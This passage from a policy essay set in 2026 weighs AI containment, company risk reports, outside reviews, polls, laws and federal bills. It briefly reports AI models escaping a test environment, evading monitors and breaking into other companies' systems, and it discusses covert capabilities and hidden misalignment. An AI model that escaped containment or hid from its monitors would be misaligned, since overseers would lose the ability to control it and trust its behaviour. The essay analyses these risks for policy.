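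The layers also need to fail independently, as nuclear engineers found when they realised that a melted core could break the containment around it. A model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be capable enough to hide from a monitor. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater skill at evading one kind of monitoring is therefore worrying, though OpenAI's monitors also inspect a model's actions and internal activity. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

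If containment improves faster than alignment, companies could use powerful models internally without releasing them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff said that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and might never reach the public. The options included keeping future frontier models in-house and halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation of models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk. A company can also use an in-house model to build a stronger one, so withholding it from the public would limit deployment but not development.

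### Amodei's case for slowing down but not stopping

In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but he still thinks the pause that thousands of people demanded in 2023 would have made little sense, because developers could have done little with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He wrote that studying alignment in them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

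Researchers could probably have made more use of a pause in 2023 than Amodei allows. He is right that nobody could have studied the behaviour of the 2026 models then, but the letter's signatories also wanted time to agree on rules that outsiders could check, which did not require a more capable model. Amodei's plan begins with something similar, outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees. Most of the safety research published in 2023 also did not need help from more capable models.

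Amodei gives two reasons for wanting slower progress now. The first is that AI has begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and the resulting acceleration could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models. The second is the Hugging Face breach. In his view, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused catastrophic damage, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet. He expects that another year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn from today's models what can go wrong.

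Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and protect each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had, without a halt to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

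His proposals would write the scaling claim into law. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Better safety techniques would then let companies scale faster, as in the formal model of an adaptive speed limit.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The concern about authoritarian states also applies mainly to a pause that leaves them out. In thezvi's view, Amodei should say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

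Amodei's position partly supports both sides of the argument over whether safety techniques weaken pressure to limit scaling. A containment failure at a rival company helped persuade him to ask for limits, but his confidence in technical safety is one of his reasons for rejecting the strictest limit. He also has a large financial interest in continuing to scale, so his stated reasons may not be the only ones.

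The breach seems to have influenced Amodei more than OpenAI's response did. Williams and Freund had suggested that a pause at a leading company might push others to act, and Anthropic did delay its own training within months of OpenAI's pauses. But Amodei's September essay cites the breach, not the pause that followed, as a reason for concern.

### Why evaluators judged the July models low-risk

Anthropic published its August risk report between the Hugging Face breach and Amodei's first essay. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report covers models up to July 15 and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". In February the company had called that risk "very low".

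In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, considers severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, and thinks safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The company concedes that its models might be better at covert action than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they scale.

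METR's first review appeared on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

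The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review's criticism is therefore more credible than praise would have been under the same terms.

If METR is right, the July models were low-risk largely because they could not yet do enough harm. Scaling up to that point had then not depended much on safety techniques, which counts against the scaling claim for those models. Further scaling would use up this margin. In a simplified calculation:

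chance of catastrophe = chance that the model is able to cause one × chance that it tries × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose, as an invented example, that these chances are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 20,000, even though the safeguards fail half the time. If a later model has a 1 in 10 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and the other two chances stay the same, the overall chance rises to 1 in 200. The safeguards would have to fail 100 times less often, or once in 200 attempts, to bring it back to 1 in 20,000. A reassuring rating for one model is therefore little evidence that the same safeguards would be good enough for the next.

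Anthropic may still have believed that its techniques contributed more to safety than they did. In the same risk report, it disclosed that a safeguard in a different area had covered less than intended. From May 2025 until April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on chats with its contractors, about 133 million in all. The filters were one of the main safeguards behind the company's releases, but the gap may have caused little danger because contractors are a much smaller group than the public.

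METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5 after a much deeper investigation, suggests that the safety margin is shrinking. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If they have, Anthropic will soon need evidence that its safeguards work on models able to do serious harm. Its decision to delay pretraining so it could work on security and alignment is consistent with that need.

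### Kimi K3.1 Pro's lower hacking score

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, limited misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro by making it less capable at hacking. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot released the model on October 23 and published its weights on November 4.

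This approach suits a model with public weights because, once people have downloaded the model, its developer can't add a filter or suspend access, as Anthropic can with Fable 5. Teaching a model knowledge it never acquired is also harder than undoing its training to refuse, although someone with enough data and computing power could probably do it.

The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement. Moonshot also seems to have kept its position despite the measure. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with public weights on an independent index of progress.

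Removing the material made the release safer if Moonshot would otherwise have published the stronger version, but if it would have kept those weights private, the removal allowed it to publish a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. Readers cannot tell from Moonshot's published scores which it would have done.

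## Public opinion, voluntary accords and bills to limit AI, 2023 to December 2026

By late 2026 the leading AI companies had published safety frameworks, put filters on their models and begun to let outside evaluators in. If these measures calm the public, the share of Americans who want AI to slow down should have fallen since 2023. It may have fallen slightly. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in August 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But the eight-point gap may come from the questions, since the earlier pollster asked what should happen and the later one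 asked about the current pace.

### Concern before and after the July 2026 incidents

Questions asked repeatedly are better evidence. Gallup has asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University asks the same about people's day-to-day lives, most recently in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two Fox News questions appear in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

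| Pollster and answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Fox News: extremely or very worried about AI | 56% in late 2023 | 63% in December 2025 |
| Fox News: confident that the federal government can regulate AI | 39% in 2023 | 36% in January 2026 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |

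Gallup's figures for 2023 to 2025 fit the claim that safety techniques weaken pressure to limit AI, since concern fell by nine points while most leading companies were adopting safety frameworks. But over roughly the same period, Fox News polls showed the share of voters worried about AI rising by seven points. Few people are likely to have read a safety framework, and many were trying chatbots for the first time, which may have reassured them more. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024.

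The 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's series had already happened by mid-March 2026, four months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, so worry about jobs is a more likely cause than the escape. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points over the same period, to 70%. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

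Quinnipiac's figure was two points lower in September, after the July incidents, than in March. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points (√(3.3² + 3.3²)), and the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The incidents are therefore unlikely to have caused a large net increase in this worry.

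Opinion about the pace of AI also looks much the same before and after July. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was 59% in a Fox News poll in January, 63% in Pew's February survey and 65% in a poll that YouGov (2026) finished on June 1. In AP-NORC's October poll, it was 64%. Differences in wording could hide a change of several points. For example, Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Without them, its figure would be 75%.

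There are signs of a reaction on other questions. YouGov polled Americans again in mid-September and published the results as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The incidents may have changed what people feared more than how many were uneasy. Demand for rules also had little room to grow, since nearly 8 in 10 voters already thought in May that federal action on AI regulation was very or extremely urgent, according to Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

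Support for a pause seems to have been lower in 2026 than in 2023, but here too the questions differed. In April 2023, 69% of respondents in YouGov (2023) supported a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development. The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for one, which may have made a pause sound modest and respectable. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey from mid-September 2026 in which 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

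### Limits that depend on safety

Many people who want to limit AI seem to favour limits that good safeguards could lift. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development; 30% of people chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported a pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. In the CBS News poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

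These answers resemble an if-then commitment, and they show how safety techniques could weaken pressure to limit AI. Someone who wants AI stopped only until an evaluator has checked it would presumably drop the demand after a convincing check, but only if they trusted the evaluator. In 2023, 82% of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and in September 2026, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. A developer that announces its own safeguard is therefore unlikely to reassure most people, though an independent body that approved the same safeguard might.

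People disagree about who should regulate AI. In December 2025, Fox News found voters almost evenly split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). In October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Yet in Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That doubt is unrelated to whether safeguards reassure people, and it may help to explain why strong concern has produced so little federal law.

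### Company frameworks in state and European law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds and what protections it applies, as the leading companies' voluntary policies already did.

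A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise to pause from its framework, as Anthropic did from its Responsible Scaling Policy, without breaking this part of the law.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way between passage and signing. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

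The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter on paper. Signing is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that accept the safety chapter agree to write a framework with defined levels of risk, and to develop or release a model only if they judge its risk acceptable by their own definition. This is close to an if-then commitment backed by a regulator, since the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

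Legislators in both American states replaced a ban on unsafe releases with a duty to describe and apply safeguards, which is one sign of weaker pressure. The companies' frameworks provided a ready alternative to the ban, but they weren't the only reason for the change. Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and AI companies and investors had lobbied hard against both bans. The frameworks also gave regulators something to enforce, because a company that ignores its own published promises can now face a fine.

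### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists their companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to have four layers of control:

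1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including any ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
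4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Business Standard points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and the accord leaves open turning the measures into law later.

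Unlike an if-then commitment, the accord sets no capability threshold or point at which a company must stop. Auditors only check whether a company's chosen controls work as intended. They could confirm that every monitor is running correctly even as the model becomes too capable for any monitor to contain.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His main argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead, and "whoever wins AI wins". A company already has commercial reasons to stop its models from breaking into other people's systems, so on this view a law would mostly add delays that Chinese developers would not face.

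Trump called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", and some of his allies also think the danger is exaggerated. CBS News quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissing "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, accepted that caution is warranted but said the warnings were "becoming a panic". By November, Trump sounded more open to some rules. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not mind "guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

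Most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. When pollsters have asked people to choose between speed and caution, they have usually chosen caution. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that in June 2024, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, commissioned that poll, so its wording may have favoured this answer.

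Officials' use of the accord largely fits the claim that safety techniques weaken pressure to limit AI. According to Basu, the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of alarming safety failures. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Nearly all the leading American developers took part, and in earlier experiments voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict regulation most when a whole industry joined.

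### Karpf's objection to company control

Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier that developers slow down and let outside evaluators monitor them with the same access as employees. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who lead OpenAI and xAI, responded favourably. The media scholar Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies should not control the pace at all. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, and expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, which gives that prediction some support.

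Karpf's most specific criticism applies equally to the accord's outside auditors. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that the threat of heavy fines gives them power. He also asked who would pay AI evaluators. He argued that if Anthropic's backers funded salaries that matched its staff's, the evaluators would depend on the people they were judging, and that if they earned a fifth as much for the same work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compared such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

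METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report that October is partial evidence against Karpf, because outside evaluators found and reported problems without legal backing. But METR could not make Anthropic change anything, and Karpf's deeper objection is about power. He cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who argued that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

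### Federal proposals

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a fourth bill in September, described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), but none of the four has become law.

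| Proposal | What it would limit | Would adequate safeguards let development continue? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. | Yes, although a company might not know in advance what counts as adequate. |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A company would need approval before it released an advanced model. | Yes, if the regulator agrees that the model is safe enough. |
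| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | The government could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. | Partly. Better safeguards could free a blocked model, but a limit on growth might apply however good they were. |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits would be illegal, and advanced development would pause. | No. The ban depends on what a system can do, however well its developer protects it. |

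The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would mostly take the decision about safety away from companies. If either passed, better safety techniques would still let companies scale, but a regulator would have to accept them. The MONITOR Act requires approval only for release, so a company could keep an unapproved model in-house and use it to build the next one, unless the regulator used its separate power to block the model.

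The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, which addresses Karpf's point about bank supervisors. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, which would narrow the dangerous valley. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace of development, the models that prompted the bill would be out of date by then.

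One advantage of a limit that does not depend on safeguards is that nobody has to judge whether they work. METR, for example, was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. If officials cannot tell good protection from bad, they could lift a conditional limit because of a mistaken test. But a permanent ban gives companies little reason to develop better protection, whereas the oil companies of 2010 built containment equipment because it would let them resume drilling. A list of precursor traits could also outlaw systems people already use, as Reason's headline suggested. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

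### The November statement on Anthropic

On November 18, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

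Anthropic had done more than most of its rivals to present itself as careful, but this reputation did not protect it from criticism. It may even have attracted some, because people can accuse a company of breaking promises only if it has made them. The signatures do not measure demand for limits on AI, however. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so some probably objected to Anthropic's conduct without wanting new restrictions.

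Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus of October 26, so the statement cannot have caused the original decision, though it might have affected how prominently Amodei announced the delay.

### Cause and timing

Pressure to limit AI can also lead companies to adopt safeguards. The companies and the White House signed the accord after a summer of containment failures, a public call from Amodei to slow down and a bill to ban superintelligence. If alarm leads companies to adopt safeguards, the years with the most safeguards will also be years of high concern, even if each safeguard calms people a little. Cohen and Einav faced a similar problem in studying seat belts.

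The flat poll results are equally hard to interpret. Between Quinnipiac's March and September surveys, Americans could have heard about models breaking into other companies' systems and about OpenAI pausing some of its training in response. If the incidents raised concern by a hypothetical 5 points and the response lowered it by 5, the polls would show no change even though the response had reduced pressure to limit AI. They would also show no change if most people had ignored both.

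Members of Congress were still promoting all four proposals two months after the accord, so it had not ended their interest in tougher rules. It may still have lost the bills some votes or delayed a hearing, but the November midterm elections would make such an effect hard to separate from ordinary politics. Better evidence would come from legislators who supported a bill before the accord, then dropped it and cited the accord as their reason. Pollsters could also describe the accord to a random half of respondents before asking everyone about the bills.
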